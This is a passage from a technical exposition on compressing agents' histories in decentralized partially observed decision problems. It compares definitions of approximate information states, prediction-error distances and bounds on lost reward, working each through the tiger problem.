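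A summary is easier to work with if it can be computed without knowing the policies. Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024) call such summaries strategy-independent in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*. Examples are an agent's most recent observation and the number of times it has taken some action.

They study games, where the distinction matters even more because the agents have different goals. They describe one kind of strategy-independent summary that guarantees that an equilibrium exists, and a stricter kind that also preserves the rewards of every equilibrium under two standard definitions. For strategy-dependent summaries, they give a counterexample in which combining sufficient private information with a common belief leaves a game with no equilibrium. They leave open whether any strategy-dependent summary can avoid this problem. A team does not have this problem, because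 the agents only need a plan that is best for all of them, and Tavafoghi and colleagues prove that the summaries preserve one.

### An exact pair of summaries for delayed sharing

When the agents share everything with a fixed delay, their private information stops growing, which makes it easier to find exact summaries. Charalambous, Guvercin and Djouadi (2026), in *Private and Common Information States in Decentralized Parallel Dynamic Programming*, give each agent two beliefs for this case:

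- The private information state is a belief about the hidden state and the other agents' private information, given everything the agent knows.
- The common information state is a belief that uses only what everyone knows.

The private belief changes with the agent's own actions and observations. It depends on the other agents' policies but not on the agent's own policy, as in the tiger example.

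There are two versions of the common belief. The first is about the state when the delay began. It doesn't depend on any agent's policy, because every agent now knows all the actions up to that point, but each agent must also keep its recent private record. The second is the coordinator's belief about the current state and every agent's private information. It depends on all the agents' policies, but it lets an agent discard its recent record and act on the two beliefs alone.

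Each agent chooses an action at each step, which leaves far fewer options to compare than the coordinator's approach of choosing a prescription for every agent. In the tiger problem with a delay of five steps, each agent has 3 actions to compare instead of 3^2,592 prescriptions.

In return, the guarantee is weaker. The policies are optimal *person by person*, meaning no agent can improve the result by changing its policy alone. The two tiger agents that blindly open the same door also meet this standard. Each agent's equations take the other agents' best policies as given, so a planner has to solve all the agents' equations together.

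The private belief can still be large. For two agents in the tiger problem with a delay of five steps, it contains 2 × 2,592 = 5,184 probabilities, and updating it requires the model. Charalambous and colleagues present their result as settling a question that Witsenhausen raised in 1971, but it does so only for person-by-person optimality, which is a weaker guarantee than the coordinator provides.

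### Finding a summary

For one agent, computing the belief over the hidden state gives a suitable summary in every POMDP. Tavafoghi and colleagues have no such general method for teams. They suggest making an educated guess at a summary for a particular problem and testing it with their four conditions.

Some guesses succeed, including one in an example from Tavafoghi and colleagues. An encoder watches a stream of data and sends signals to a decoder, which must reconstruct each item after a delay. Suppose the odds of each new item depend only on the two before it, and the decoder's target at each step is the item from five steps earlier. Everything the decoder receives is common information, because the encoder knows what it sent. The decoder therefore needs no private summary, and the encoder needs to keep only the current item and the five before it, however long the stream is. For delayed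 sharing in general, Tavafoghi and colleagues find nothing to remove, and their summary is the agent's whole private record since the delay began.

A planner that has the model can also look for histories to merge at each step. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) merges two of an agent's histories when they give the same probabilities for the hidden state and the other agents' histories. After both tiger agents have listened twice, "left, right" and "right, left" can be merged, so each agent has three histories instead of four. The planner then has 27² = 729 pairs of deterministic prescriptions to consider instead of 81² = 6,561, and the best plan has exactly the same value.

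This method finds exact summaries, but it starts from a particular past policy, so the planner has to repeat the comparison for each past policy it considers. The number of distinct histories is also not guaranteed to stop growing, and the planner needs the model to compute the odds. Kao and Subramanian likewise say it is unclear how a team that does not know the model could find summaries that meet the four conditions.

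Tavafoghi and colleagues leave open whether every team problem has exact summaries of a fixed size. Mao and colleagues note that it is generally hard even to tell whether a given problem has any summary more compact than the full history, so they learn a summary from data and accept that it will meet the conditions only approximately.

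## Step three: measure how far a summary falls short

A summary learned from data will almost never meet the exact conditions, so a designer needs to know how far it falls short. For one agent, it is enough to measure the errors in predicting rewards and in predicting what comes next. For a team, several competing definitions differ in what they compress and in whether two different records may share a summary.

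### Two errors for one agent

Subramanian and colleagues define an *approximate information state* (AIS) as a summary σ(h) that comes with two estimates. The reward estimate r̂(z, a) is a guess at the expected reward for action a when the summary is z. The predictor P̂(z, a) gives the probability of each possible next summary. The summary has *reward error* ε and *prediction error* δ if, at every step, for every history h and every action a:

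- |E[reward | h, a] − r̂(σ(h), a)| ≤ ε
- the distance between P(next summary | h, a) and P̂(σ(h), a) is at most δ

If both errors are zero, these conditions reduce to the exact ones. The estimates can be any numbers close enough to the truth for every history that shares a summary. They need not be averages over those histories.

As in the exact case, a designer can instead check that the summary updates step by step and predicts the next observation, but the predictions need only be close. How close they must be depends on the update rule. If it can make a small difference between observations ten times as large in the summaries, the predictions may need to be ten times as accurate.

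If the summary is a rounded belief, its errors can be worked out in advance. Suppose the single agent in the tiger problem rounds its belief to the nearest hundredth, which leaves 101 possible summaries. The probability for each door is then off by at most 0.005, so the two are off by at most 0.01 in total. Subramanian and colleagues show that the reward error is at most this total times the range of rewards. The rewards run from −100 to 10, so ε is at most 1.1. (The true figure is 0.55, because the belief is off by only 0.005.) They also show that δ is at most three times the total, or 0.03, under one measure of distance.

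The agent has to round the exact belief to get its summary. If it keeps only the rounded value and updates that, the rounding errors can build up from step to step. To avoid this, it must either keep the exact belief as well or recompute it from the history, which the summary was supposed to replace. The basic definition of an AIS allows both, since it does not say how the agent obtains its summary.

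### Distance between two predictions

The reward error is a difference between two numbers, but the prediction error compares two probability distributions. Subramanian and colleagues use a family of distances that all work in the same way. Take a set of test functions, each of which assigns a number to every outcome. Find the average of each function under both distributions. The distance is the largest gap that any function in the set produces. This suits planning because future reward is itself a function of the next summary. The set of test functions determines which distance it is:

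- **Total variation** allows any function with values between −1 and 1. The result is the sum of the differences between the probabilities, ignoring signs. Most authors halve it, so that it runs from 0 to 1, and the figures below follow them. Subramanian and colleagues do not.
- **Wasserstein distance** allows functions that change by at most 1 between outcomes that are a distance of 1 apart. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, use an equivalent definition. If probability were earth, this would be the least average distance one would have to carry it to turn one pile into the other.
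- **Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) allows functions built from a *kernel*, a formula for how alike two outcomes are. For one convenient group of kernels, its square is E[d(X, W)] − ½E[d(X, X′)] − ½E[d(W, W′)]. Here X and X′ are independent draws from one distribution, W and W′ are independent draws from the other, and d is either the distance between two draws or a power of it, up to the square.

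For example, suppose an agent in the tiger problem has a count of 0 and listens. Its next count will be 1 or −1, each with probability 0.5. The table compares three wrong predictions with this truth:

| Predicted next count | Total variation | Wasserstein | MMD, d is distance | MMD, d is squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (probability 0.6) or −1 (0.4) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| 1 (0.5), −1 (0.4) or −9 (0.1) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.8 |
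| 0 for certain | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |

Total variation gives the first two predictions the same score, since each puts a tenth of the probability in the wrong place. It doesn't account for how far off that place is. Wasserstein distance does, so it penalizes the −9.

With squared distances, MMD measures only the gap between the two averages. Both averages in the last row are 0, so MMD is 0 even though the distributions differ. Subramanian and colleagues use this version in their experiments because it is easy to compute from samples. They point out that for continuous quantities it makes sense only if the outcome is nearly certain. For a discrete outcome, they avoid the problem by giving each possible value its own coordinate. MMD then compares the two lists of probabilities, and "0 for certain" would score 1.22.

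Wasserstein distance also depends on the units of the summary. If a designer divides every number in an embedding by 100, δ falls a hundredfold, although the embedding holds the same information. The guarantee does not improve, because future reward now changes 100 times as much per unit of the summary. So a small δ means little unless one also knows how steeply the value function changes with the summary.

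Each of these distances is also stricter than a planner needs, because it covers a whole set of functions and the planner uses only its value function. Subramanian and colleagues note that replacing the distance with the gap for that one function gives a tighter bound, but a designer can calculate this gap only after planning with the summary.

*Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2023) compares sets of possible outcomes instead of probabilities. Its reward error is the gap between the worst possible costs, and its prediction error is the *Hausdorff distance*, the furthest that any member of either set lies from the nearest member of the other. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time Horizon* (Dave, Faros and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to problems with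 no last step. By this standard, a blank summary is perfect for the tiger problem, because no number of sounds ever rules out the tiger being behind either door, so the agent should never open one.

### Keeping only the last sound

The simplest way to stop a record from growing is to keep only its latest entry. In the two-agent tiger problem, an agent that has heard two sounds and kept only the last cannot tell "left, left" from "right, left". The table shows what each history implies, assuming both agents have only listened, and the single guess that comes closest to both values.

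| | After left, left | After right, left | Best single guess | Error of that guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the tiger is on the left | 0.970 | 0.5 | 0.735 | 0.235 |
| Expected reward if this agent opens the right-hand door and the other listens | 5.7 | −46 | −20.2 | 25.8 |
| Chance that the next sound is from the left | 0.829 | 0.5 | 0.664 | 0.164 |
| Chance that the other agent heard two lefts | 0.701 | 0.373 | 0.537 | 0.164 |

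*Active Neural Matter* (2026) states that if two histories share a summary, any prediction from the summary is wrong for at least one of them by at least half the distance between the correct predictions. This is because the predictor has the same input in both cases and must give the same answer. The best guess is the midpoint, whose error is exactly half the distance. With more than two histories, the error can be larger. If three histories lead with certainty to three different outcomes, the total variation between any two of them is 1, but the best shared prediction is off by 2/3 rather than 1/2.

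A designer who has a model, or enough data, can reject a summary without training anything by comparing what follows two histories that the summary merges. In one of the paper's tests on AI workflows, the summary kept the exact text excerpts but not their order. The outputs were at least 0.75 apart in total variation, so any prediction from that summary had to be off by at least 0.375 in at least one case.

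The errors of the last-sound summary grow with the length of the game. After eight sounds, "eight lefts" and "seven rights, then a left" have the same summary, although the agent should be almost certain of opposite things. The reward error is then at least 55. If both agents keep only their last sound, they can never be sure enough to open a door, so in the three-step game they do best to listen throughout, for a total of −6 instead of 5.19.

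### Three ways to define the errors for a team

A team has two kinds of record to compress, common and private, and researchers differ in which they compress.

Subramanian and colleagues apply the AIS to the coordinator. The coordinator's history consists of the common information and the prescriptions given so far. The two conditions are the same as for one agent, with prescriptions in place of actions, but the AIS does not reduce the size of the prescriptions.

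Mao and colleagues compress the private information instead. The coordinator's belief then covers the hidden state and everyone's embeddings, and they call it the compressed common belief. The embeddings and this belief together form an *(ε, δ)-information state embedding* if two conditions hold for every possible record and every combination of actions. First, the expected reward given the embeddings and the compressed belief must be within ε of the expected reward given the uncompressed versions. Second, the distribution of the next compressed belief given the compressed information must be within δ, in Wasserstein distance, of its distribution given the uncompressed information.

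Kao and Subramanian first compress each agent's private history into an *approximate sufficient private state*, then compress the coordinator's history into an *approximate sufficient common state*. Each state has its own pair of errors.

| Definition | What it compresses | What it must predict | Must the map be injective? | Must it update from its own last value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanian and colleagues: coordinator's AIS | Common information and past prescriptions | Reward and the next AIS | No | No, but there is a version that does |
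| Mao and colleagues: information state embedding | Each agent's private information | Reward and the next compressed common belief | Yes | No |
| Kao and Subramanian: approximate sufficient private state | Each agent's private history | Reward and every agent's next observation, including the common one | No | Yes |
| Kao and Subramanian: approximate sufficient common state | Common observations and past prescriptions | Reward and the next common observation | No | Yes |

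An *injective* map never gives two different inputs the same output. If the map from full records to embeddings is injective, a prescription on embeddings can reproduce any prescription on full records, and Mao and colleagues use this in their proof. They argue that such a map can still compress, because compression means using fewer numbers, and a summary with fewer numbers can still take a different value for each record. For example, an agent could write ten sounds as one decimal, with a 1 for each left and a 2 for each right. The summary is then one number instead of ten, but it still has 1,024 possible values.

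Kao and Subramanian call the injectivity requirement impractical. An injective summary leaves the coordinator with as many prescriptions to choose from as before, and it rules out useful summaries such as the count of lefts minus rights. A computer also cannot keep meeting the requirement as histories grow. A summary made of ten 32-bit numbers has 2^320 possible values, and an agent with two observations and three actions has more possible histories than that from the 125th step onwards.

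Error tolerances are also odd if the map is injective. Anyone who knows an injective map can reverse it, so the embeddings contain everything in the full records. If the agents have followed the same policies in both cases, the true expected reward is the same given the embeddings or the full records, and both errors are zero. The errors can be above zero only if learned estimates replace the true probabilities or the map is not injective.

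The prediction condition of Mao and colleagues also barely constrains a summary in a plain Dec-POMDP. The agents never learn anything in common, so the coordinator can calculate its next belief from its current one and its prescriptions. With nothing uncertain to predict, a summary cannot fail the condition by forgetting something. Injectivity is what stops an agent from discarding information that it will need later.

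The definition of the private state instead compares predictions of every agent's next observation, made from the point of view of an imaginary supervisor who sees all the agents' histories. The supervisor suits a common way of training teams, in which one system sees everything while the agents learn and each agent then acts alone. Because each agent updates its summary from the previous value, it can't recover information it has dropped. If that information matters for a later reward, the omission will show up in the reward error at that step.

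Error values from different definitions are not directly comparable. Kao and Subramanian allow a gap in expected reward of a quarter of their private reward error, and a distance of an eighth of their private prediction error, which makes their later theorem tidier. They also compare the full histories with the true average given the summaries, whereas an AIS may use any estimate. Suppose both tiger agents keep only their last sound, and both heard "right, left". Given the summaries, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.970, and the expected reward when one agent opens the right-hand door while the other listens is 5.7. Given the full histories, the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, and the expected reward for the same actions is −46. The gap is 51.7, so the private reward error is at least four times that, or 207.

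### A bad summary that does no harm

All these definitions require the errors to be small for every history, including histories the agent will never meet. A second summary for the single-agent tiger problem shows how much this matters. It is the count of lefts minus rights, updated after each sound and kept between −2 and 2, so it has five possible values however long the game lasts.

After a single sound from the left, the counter is at 1 and the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. If the agent instead hears five sounds from the right and then three from the left, the counter drops to −2, stays there, and climbs back to 1. But the agent has heard two more sounds from the right than from the left, so the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.030. Opening the right-hand door is worth −6.5 in the first case and −96.7 in the second, so any single estimate for both is off by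 at least 45.1 in one of them.

Histories of equal length can be even further apart. Seven lefts followed by a right also leave the counter at 1, but the tiger is then almost certainly on the left, which raises the error to 53.3. The last-sound summary has an error of 55 after eight sounds, so the counter is hardly better on this measure.

However, both errors are zero for every history the agent meets if it opens a door as soon as the counter reaches 2 or −2 and then resets the counter to zero. This agent would have opened the left-hand door after the second of those five rights. The counter never has to go past its limit, so it always equals the true count since the last door opened. Over a long game, this policy also earns more than waiting for a lead of three, about 1.08 per step compared with about 0.99.

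The last-sound summary makes errors on common histories, because it treats "left, left" and "right, left" as the same and both occur often. After two sounds, even an agent that estimates the reward for opening a door with the correct average over the histories it can't tell apart is off by 19.6 on average.

Which histories occur depends on the policy. An agent that always listens eight times will hear five rights followed by three lefts about once in 1,300 games. It will reach the counter's limit much more often, since its first three sounds agree 62% of the time. The error is then mild. Opening the best door is worth 9.4, and the counter implies 6.7.

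Some theories therefore do not require a summary to be accurate for every history. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that their shortened common record does not meet the conditions of any of the three frameworks, which must hold for every history. They require only that the errors be small on average, and describe this change as the key to their results on efficient planning and learning.

Bozkurt and colleagues combine the two approaches. They study agents that estimate the hidden state and then act as if the estimate were certain. They compute the average distance between the estimate and the true state after each history, then derive ε and δ from the largest average over all histories. In the tiger problem, with the doors a distance of 1 apart, this average is largest when both doors are equally likely to hide the tiger. Any guess is then wrong half the time, so the average is 0.5 and ε is 55.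 The large ε is justified here because such an agent would never listen for the tiger, since it always acts as if it knew where the tiger was. Bozkurt and colleagues point out that agents of this kind never give up reward to gain information.

Training, too, usually reduces an average error over the histories that the agent has met. A low average can be misleading, because to choose well an agent must also judge actions that it does not currently take. Suppose the agent with the capped counter has reached 2 and has two steps left. If it opens the right-hand door now and listens at the last step, it expects 5.7. If it listens once more and opens the door only after another sound from the left, it expects 6.6, because three matching sounds make it 99.5% sure. But the counter would stay at 2 after the third sound, and the agent's estimate for 2 comes from histories with a lead of exactly two.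 It therefore values listening at only 4.4, so it opens the door and loses 0.9 on average. Its data cannot correct the mistake, because it never listens long enough to hear the third sound.

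## Step four: turn prediction error into a limit on lost reward

The agent with the capped counter lost 0.9 because its summary predicted badly in one situation. Before any agent acts, a designer would like to know how large such losses can get, using only the reward error ε and the prediction error δ. For a single planner, a short calculation gives this limit. Teams are harder because the agents' private records need compressing too. The known limits for teams either require a summary that keeps every record distinct or grow so fast that they often exceed the total reward available.

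### The limit for a single planner

The planner has a summary σ(h) of each history, a reward estimate r̂ and a predictor P̂ of the next summary. It runs the usual dynamic program on these estimates:

W_t(z) = max over actions a of { r̂(z, a) + average of W_{t+1} over the next summaries, with the odds from P̂(z, a) },

with W equal to zero after the last step. V is still the true value function over full histories. Subramanian and colleagues prove that V_t(h) and W_t(σ(h)) never differ by more than a number α_t, which also starts at zero after the last step:

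α_t = ε_t + ρ(W_{t+1}) × δ_t + α_{t+1}.

Here ρ(W_{t+1}) is the *sensitivity* of the value function, the most that its average can change for each unit of prediction error.

The proof compares the true value of an action with its value in the planner's program. Three replacements turn one into the other:

1. Replace the true expected reward with the estimate r̂. This changes the value by at most ε_t.
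2. Replace V at the next history with W at the next summary. The proof works backwards, so it has already shown that these differ by at most α_{t+1}.
3. Replace the true odds of each next summary with the predicted odds. This changes the average of W by at most ρ(W_{t+1}) × δ_t.

Every action's value is therefore off by at most α_t. The maximum of a set of values changes by no more than the largest change in any one of them, so the highest action value is also off by at most α_t.

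For example, suppose a game has ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, a reward error of 0.1, a prediction error of 0.01 and a sensitivity of 5. At the last step there is no future step to predict, so α is the reward error, 0.1. Working backward, α grows to 0.25 at the ninth step, 0.40 at the eighth, and 1.45 at the first. The planner's estimate for the whole game is within 1.45 of the true value, and the total reward can be at most 10.

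### What sensitivity measures

Each distance between predictions comes with a set of test functions. The sensitivity of a value function is the factor by which one must shrink it to fit into that set:

- For total variation as Subramanian and colleagues define it, without halving, it is half the difference between the highest and lowest values. A ten-step game with rewards between 0 and 1 has values between 0 and 10, so the sensitivity is at most 5.
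- For Wasserstein distance, it is the steepest slope of the value function, which is why dividing an embedding by 100 gains nothing.
- For maximum mean discrepancy, it is a measure of size that depends on the kernel.

At the last step of the one-agent tiger game, W is −1 if the count of lefts minus rights is 0, and 6.7 if the count is 2 or −2. Its sensitivity is about 3.8 for both total variation and Wasserstein distance. Maximum mean discrepancy with squared distances allows only straight-line test functions, and no straight line passes through these three points, so the sensitivity is infinite and this step gives no limit on lost reward. Giving each count its own coordinate fixes this, because every function of the count is linear in the new coordinates.

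A planner can compute the sensitivity of W because it has already computed W. Subramanian and colleagues also prove a version of the bound that uses the sensitivity of the true value function V instead, which helps when how steep V can be is known from theory.

### What the agent loses by following the plan

The lost reward is how much less the agent earns by following the plan than it would under the best policy. This can differ from the error in the planner's estimate. Subramanian and colleagues show that the loss is at most 2α_t, or 2.9 in the example, where the estimate is off by 1.45.

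The factor of two comes from adding two gaps. The best policy's true value is within α_t of the planner's estimate, and that estimate is within α_t of the true value of the agent's plan. The second bound follows from the same three replacements, applied to the agent's plan instead of the best one. The factor can matter even in a single step. Suppose one action is worth 1.0 and another 0.8, and the planner estimates both at 0.9. Each estimate is off by only 0.1, but the planner may pick the worse action and lose 0.2.

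A similar limit holds for any policy that uses the summary. So if the estimated values of two policies in the learned model differ by more than the sum of their limits, the policy with the higher estimate is actually better.

### Games without a last step

If the game never ends, planners usually apply a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, so that a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as a reward now. The limit on the gap in value becomes

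α = (ε + γρδ) / (1 − γ),

and the loss from following the plan is again at most 2α. The formula is what remains of the recursion when α is the same at every step: α = ε + γρδ + γα. The proof cuts the game off at a distant step, applies the finite limit, and moves the cut further and further away. Discounting makes the rewards beyond the cut negligible, provided that there is a fixed range for rewards. The estimates r̂ and P̂ must also be the same at every step.

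With a discount factor of 0.9, the errors in the example again give a limit of 1.45, and the total reward is still at most 10. With 0.99, the limit is 14.95 and the total reward is at most 100. But the sensitivity also tends to rise with γ, because the value function adds up more rewards. With total variation, the prediction-error part of the limit grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). Subramanian and colleagues point out that earlier limits for similar summaries grew with the cube.

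Even the improved limit can be far too cautious. For a single agent that rounds its belief, they derive a limit of

2ηr/(1 − γ) + 6γηr/(1 − γ)²,

where η is the total error in the belief and r is the largest reward or penalty. If the agent in the tiger problem rounds to the nearest hundredth, η is 0.01 and r is 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 20 + 540 = 560. Opening a random door at every step has a total value of −450, and no policy can earn more than 100, so a limit of 560 does not even exclude opening doors at random. Yet the rounded beliefs after leads of 0, 1, 2 and 3 sounds are 0.50, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.99, so the agent can still tell these situations apart.

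### A team whose embeddings keep every record distinct

The coordinator is a single planner, so Subramanian and colleagues prove the same limits for it, α_t for the value and 2α_t for the plan. But their result covers only a summary of the common information.

Mao and colleagues deal with the private records. They compare the coordinator's true value function with the one it computes from the agents' embeddings and the compressed common belief. With T steps in the game, they state that the two differ at step t by at most

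(T − t + 1)(ε + L_V δ).

L_V, the steepest slope of the value function as the compressed belief changes, has the same role as ρ. In the example, the limit is 10 × (0.1 + 0.05) = 1.5. This limit is slightly more than 1.45 because it includes a prediction error for the last step, when there is nothing left to predict.

The theorem assumes that L_V is finite. Mao and colleagues call this assumption mild because a coordinator's value function over uncompressed beliefs consists of flat pieces joined together, and such a function has a largest slope. But for a belief made up of 50 probabilities, in a ten-step game with rewards between 0 and 1, that slope could be as high as about 35, which would raise the limit from 1.5 to 4.5.

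The proof starts from the best prescription on full records and constructs a prescription on embeddings that produces the same actions. This requires the map from records to embeddings to be injective. If "left, left" and "right, left" had the same embedding, no rule on embeddings could open a door after the first and listen after the second, as the best prescription might require. With an injective map, each embedding belongs to one record, so the rule can copy that record's action. The rest resembles the single-planner proof. Because the actions are the same, the expected rewards differ by at most ε and the future values by at most L_V δ, and the gap from later steps carries over. The prescription the coordinator chooses does at least as well in its program as the copied one.

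Mao and colleagues state the theorem for gaps in either direction, but their printed proof shows only that the true value is not far above the computed value. The missing half is that the computed value is not far above the true one. Overestimation is the more dangerous mistake, since a planner may choose a plan precisely because it overestimates that plan's value. The missing half can be proved with similar steps in reverse, starting from the best prescription on embeddings and applying it to full records. This is always possible because an agent can compute its embedding from its record, and it does not need an injective map.

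Even with both halves, the theorem limits only the gap between two value functions. The paper gives no limit on the reward the agents earn by following the plan. Doubling the gap, as in the single-planner argument, would suggest a limit of 3.0. The paper also notes that the sizes of ε and δ are generally unclear for its neural network embedding, so the formula can't be evaluated for that network.

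### Whether an injective map saves anything

The dispute over injective maps is about what counts as compression. Kao and Subramanian measure it by the number of policies left to choose from, which an injective map does not reduce. Mao and colleagues measure it by how many numbers the embedding contains, and add that embeddings in topology are injective by definition.

Both counts are valid, but they matter to different methods. A neural network takes a list of numbers as input and can treat similar lists in similar ways, so a shorter list makes the network smaller and easier to train. A planner that searches through prescriptions has to consider every possible value, so an injective map does not speed it up. The theorem applies to this kind of planner, because it assumes that the coordinator finds the best prescription at every step.

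A short list can also be hard for a network to use. If an agent writes its sounds as one long decimal, "ten lefts" and "nine lefts, then a right" differ only in the tenth digit, although the last sound carries as much information as the first. A standard 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven digits, so the last few sounds would be lost and the map would no longer be injective.

### When a summary merges records

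Kao and Subramanian drop the requirement. They compress the private records with errors ε_p and δ_p, and the common record with errors ε_c and δ_c. Suppose that n steps remain after the current one, the game has T steps, and R is the largest reward. The true value function then exceeds the compressed one by at most

n(n+1)/2 × (ε_p + TRδ_p) + (n+1)(ε_p + ε_c) + nTRδ_c.

The common errors add a term proportional to the remaining time, as in the single-planner limit, while the private errors add a term that grows with the square of that time.

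Suppose two sets of private records have the same summaries, and the agents take the same actions after both. The expected immediate rewards are then almost equal, and so are the probabilities of what the agents observe next. Each summary updates from its previous value, so if the agents observe the same things, the summaries will still match at the next step. The small differences therefore recur at every remaining step, and the total values of the two sets differ by an amount proportional to n.

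Now suppose the agents act on summaries at one step only and return to their full records afterwards. Each summary has one record chosen as its representative, and agents with that summary take the action that the best prescription assigns to that record. Agents with other records will sometimes take the wrong action, which can affect the rest of the game. The lost reward is at most n(ε_p + TRδ_p) + ε_p. An injective map avoids this loss, because each record is its own representative.

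Agents that use summaries throughout can incur this loss at every step. With ε_p = 0.1 and δ_p = 0.01 in the ten-step game, the loss is at most 0.1 at the last step, 0.3 at the ninth, 0.5 at the eighth, and so on up to 1.9 at the first, which adds up to at most 10 over the whole game.

### A missing condition

The limit can fail even when the summaries meet the stated conditions, as in a one-step game that begins with a fair coin toss. The second agent sees the coin, and the first gets a reading that is correct 90% of the time. The team earns 1 if the first agent names the side that came up. The second agent's summary is the side it saw, and the first agent's summary is blank.

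Kao and Subramanian compare predictions from all the summaries combined to predictions from all the records combined. The second agent's summary contains the side of the coin, so the summaries predict the reward perfectly, both errors are zero, and the formula gives a limit of zero. But the first agent cannot see its partner's summary. Its own summary is blank, so it is right half the time instead of 90% of the time, and the team loses 0.4 in reward.

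The proof goes wrong by choosing one representative for each combination of summaries and copying its actions, which lets the first agent's action depend on the second agent's summary. The fourth condition of Tavafoghi and colleagues excludes this example because it requires each agent's summary to predict the other agents' summaries as well as the agent's full record does. The limit needs some condition of this kind.

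The published version of Kao and Subramanian also concludes from the same reasoning that a planner can choose the best joint action separately for each combination of private records, which would cut the search from doubly exponential to exponential. In the coin game, the first agent would then have to name the side that only the second agent saw.

### The limits side by side

Each limit in the table is calculated for the same ten-step game, with rewards between 0 and 1, a reward error of 0.1, a prediction error of 0.01 and a sensitivity of 5. The calculation for Kao and Subramanian also treats the common record as compressed without error.

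| Limit | What it covers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanian and colleagues, value | A single planner's history, or a team's common record | 10 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.05 | 1.45 |
| Subramanian and colleagues, plan | The same | 2 × 1.45 | 2.9 |
| Mao and colleagues, value | Private records, with an injective map | 10 × 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Kao and Subramanian, with ε_p = 0.1 and δ_p = 0.01 | Private records, merging allowed | 45 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 | 10 |
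| Kao and Subramanian, with measured errors of 0.1 and 0.01 | The same | 45 × 1.2 + 10 × 0.4 | 58 |

The most a team can earn is 10, so a limit of 10 does not rule out a team that earns nothing. The limit in the last row is larger because Kao and Subramanian's ε_p and δ_p are four and eight times the measured errors, so 0.1 and 0.01 become 0.4 and 0.08 in the formula. Bringing the limit just below 1, a tenth of the attainable reward, would take a measured reward error of about 0.002 and a prediction error of about 0.00015.

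The formula also sets the sensitivity to TR, the largest possible total reward, which is 10 here instead of 5. This explains only a small part of the difference, since the fourth row would still be 7.75 with a sensitivity of 5. The rest comes from merging records.

Longer games widen the difference. With 100 steps and the same errors, Kao and Subramanian's limit is 5,455, while the most reward attainable is 100. Mao and colleagues' limit is 15 if the sensitivity stays at 5. But values can now reach 100, so the sensitivity may grow too, and at 50 the limit would be 60. This limit can therefore grow faster than the remaining time, although it looks proportional to it.

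These are upper limits, and real losses can be much smaller. In the three-step, two-agent tiger game, agents that remember only the last sound they heard earn −6 instead of 5.19, a loss of about 11. Their private reward error is at least 207, so the formula gives a limit of more than 1,200, although no plan could lose more than 363. Kao and Subramanian caution that the result does not describe the losses of a practical learning system, which also depend on how quickly the system learns its summary and its policy.

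### Average errors instead of worst-case errors

All these limits use the largest error over every possible history, however rare. Liu and Zhang's *expected approximate common information model* uses an average instead. It compresses the common record and updates the compressed version step by step as the agents share new information. For each compressed record and set of prescriptions, it estimates the expected reward and predicts what the agents will share next.

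The estimation and prediction errors are averages over the histories a policy produces. They must be small for every policy the agents could have followed up to that point, so a history is unimportant only if no policy is likely to reach it. The capped counter in the tiger problem therefore still has an error, because an agent that always listens often runs past the cap.

Liu and Zhang give two reasons for the change. Errors on very rare histories are harmless, and some problems would require exponentially many summaries to keep errors small for every history, even when observations are informative.

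Suppose that a reward estimate is off by 1 on histories that occur with probability at most 0.001, whatever the agents do, and correct on all others. The worst-case reward error is 1, and over ten steps a worst-case limit is at least 10. The average error is 0.001, and it adds only 0.02 to the limit that Liu and Zhang prove for a plan made with their model:

2Hε_r + H²ε_z + Hε_e.

H is the number of steps, ε_r is the average reward error, ε_z is the average prediction error, and ε_e is the planner's error in solving each step. With H = 10, ε_r = 0.1 and ε_z = 0.01, the limit on lost reward is 3.0 + 10ε_e, close to the single planner's 2.9. The limit assumes that the coordinator's belief does not depend on the agents' earlier policies, which is true with a one-step delay. The method does not compress private information, and its running time grows with the number of possible private records.

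In its basic form, the limit bounds only how far the plan is from an equilibrium. The two tiger agents that blindly open the same door are in equilibrium, so a small limit does not mean that a team has lost little reward.

### What a learner can guarantee

The planner above has a model of the system. A team that does not know the model has to collect data, and its estimates depend on the policies that produced the data. Liu and Zhang therefore define the learner's model in terms of those policies. For each compressed common record, it uses the probabilities of the hidden state and private records under the data-collecting policies. These policies choose actions at random for the last few steps before each estimate, so that the learner also sees the results of actions it would not normally take.

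A learner that tried every prescription would need far too much data. If each of two agents has 12 possible private records and three actions, there are about 2.8 × 10^11 pairs of deterministic prescriptions. Liu and Zhang instead have the learner estimate how likely each combination of private records is, and what follows each joint action for each combination. With 144 combinations and 9 joint actions, the learner has 1,296 cases to learn about. It can calculate the effect of any prescription from these estimates.

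Learning adds (H² + H) times the estimation error to the limit. With H = 10 steps, an estimation error of 0.01 adds 1.1. The guarantee is no longer certain, but with more data the designer can bring the probability that it holds as close to 1 as they want.

How much data this takes depends on how informative the observations are. Liu and Zhang measure this with a number g. If two beliefs about the state differ by some amount, the odds of the next joint observation must differ by at least g times that amount. When both agents in the tiger problem listen, g is 0.7. After a door opens, the sounds mean nothing and g is zero, so the tiger problem as a whole does not qualify. If g is above zero, and the agents share information in one of several standard ways, the number of samples and the running time are both at most about

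(AO)^(C log(SHO/(gε)) / g⁴).

A, O and S are the numbers of joint actions, joint observations and states, C is a constant, and ε here is the error that the designer will accept in the final plan. This is quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. But halving g makes the exponent more than 16 times as large. Liu and Zhang also show that sharing and informative observations are both necessary, because if either is missing, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

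To turn the equilibrium guarantee into a limit on the team's lost reward, the planner must solve the NP-hard problem of choosing the best combination of prescriptions at each step. Liu and Zhang identify three kinds of team for which this takes only polynomial time:

- **Turns.** Only one agent at a time can affect the state, and the reward is a sum of separate parts for each agent's action.
- **Nested information.** The agents form a hierarchy in which each one's private information includes that of the agents below it.
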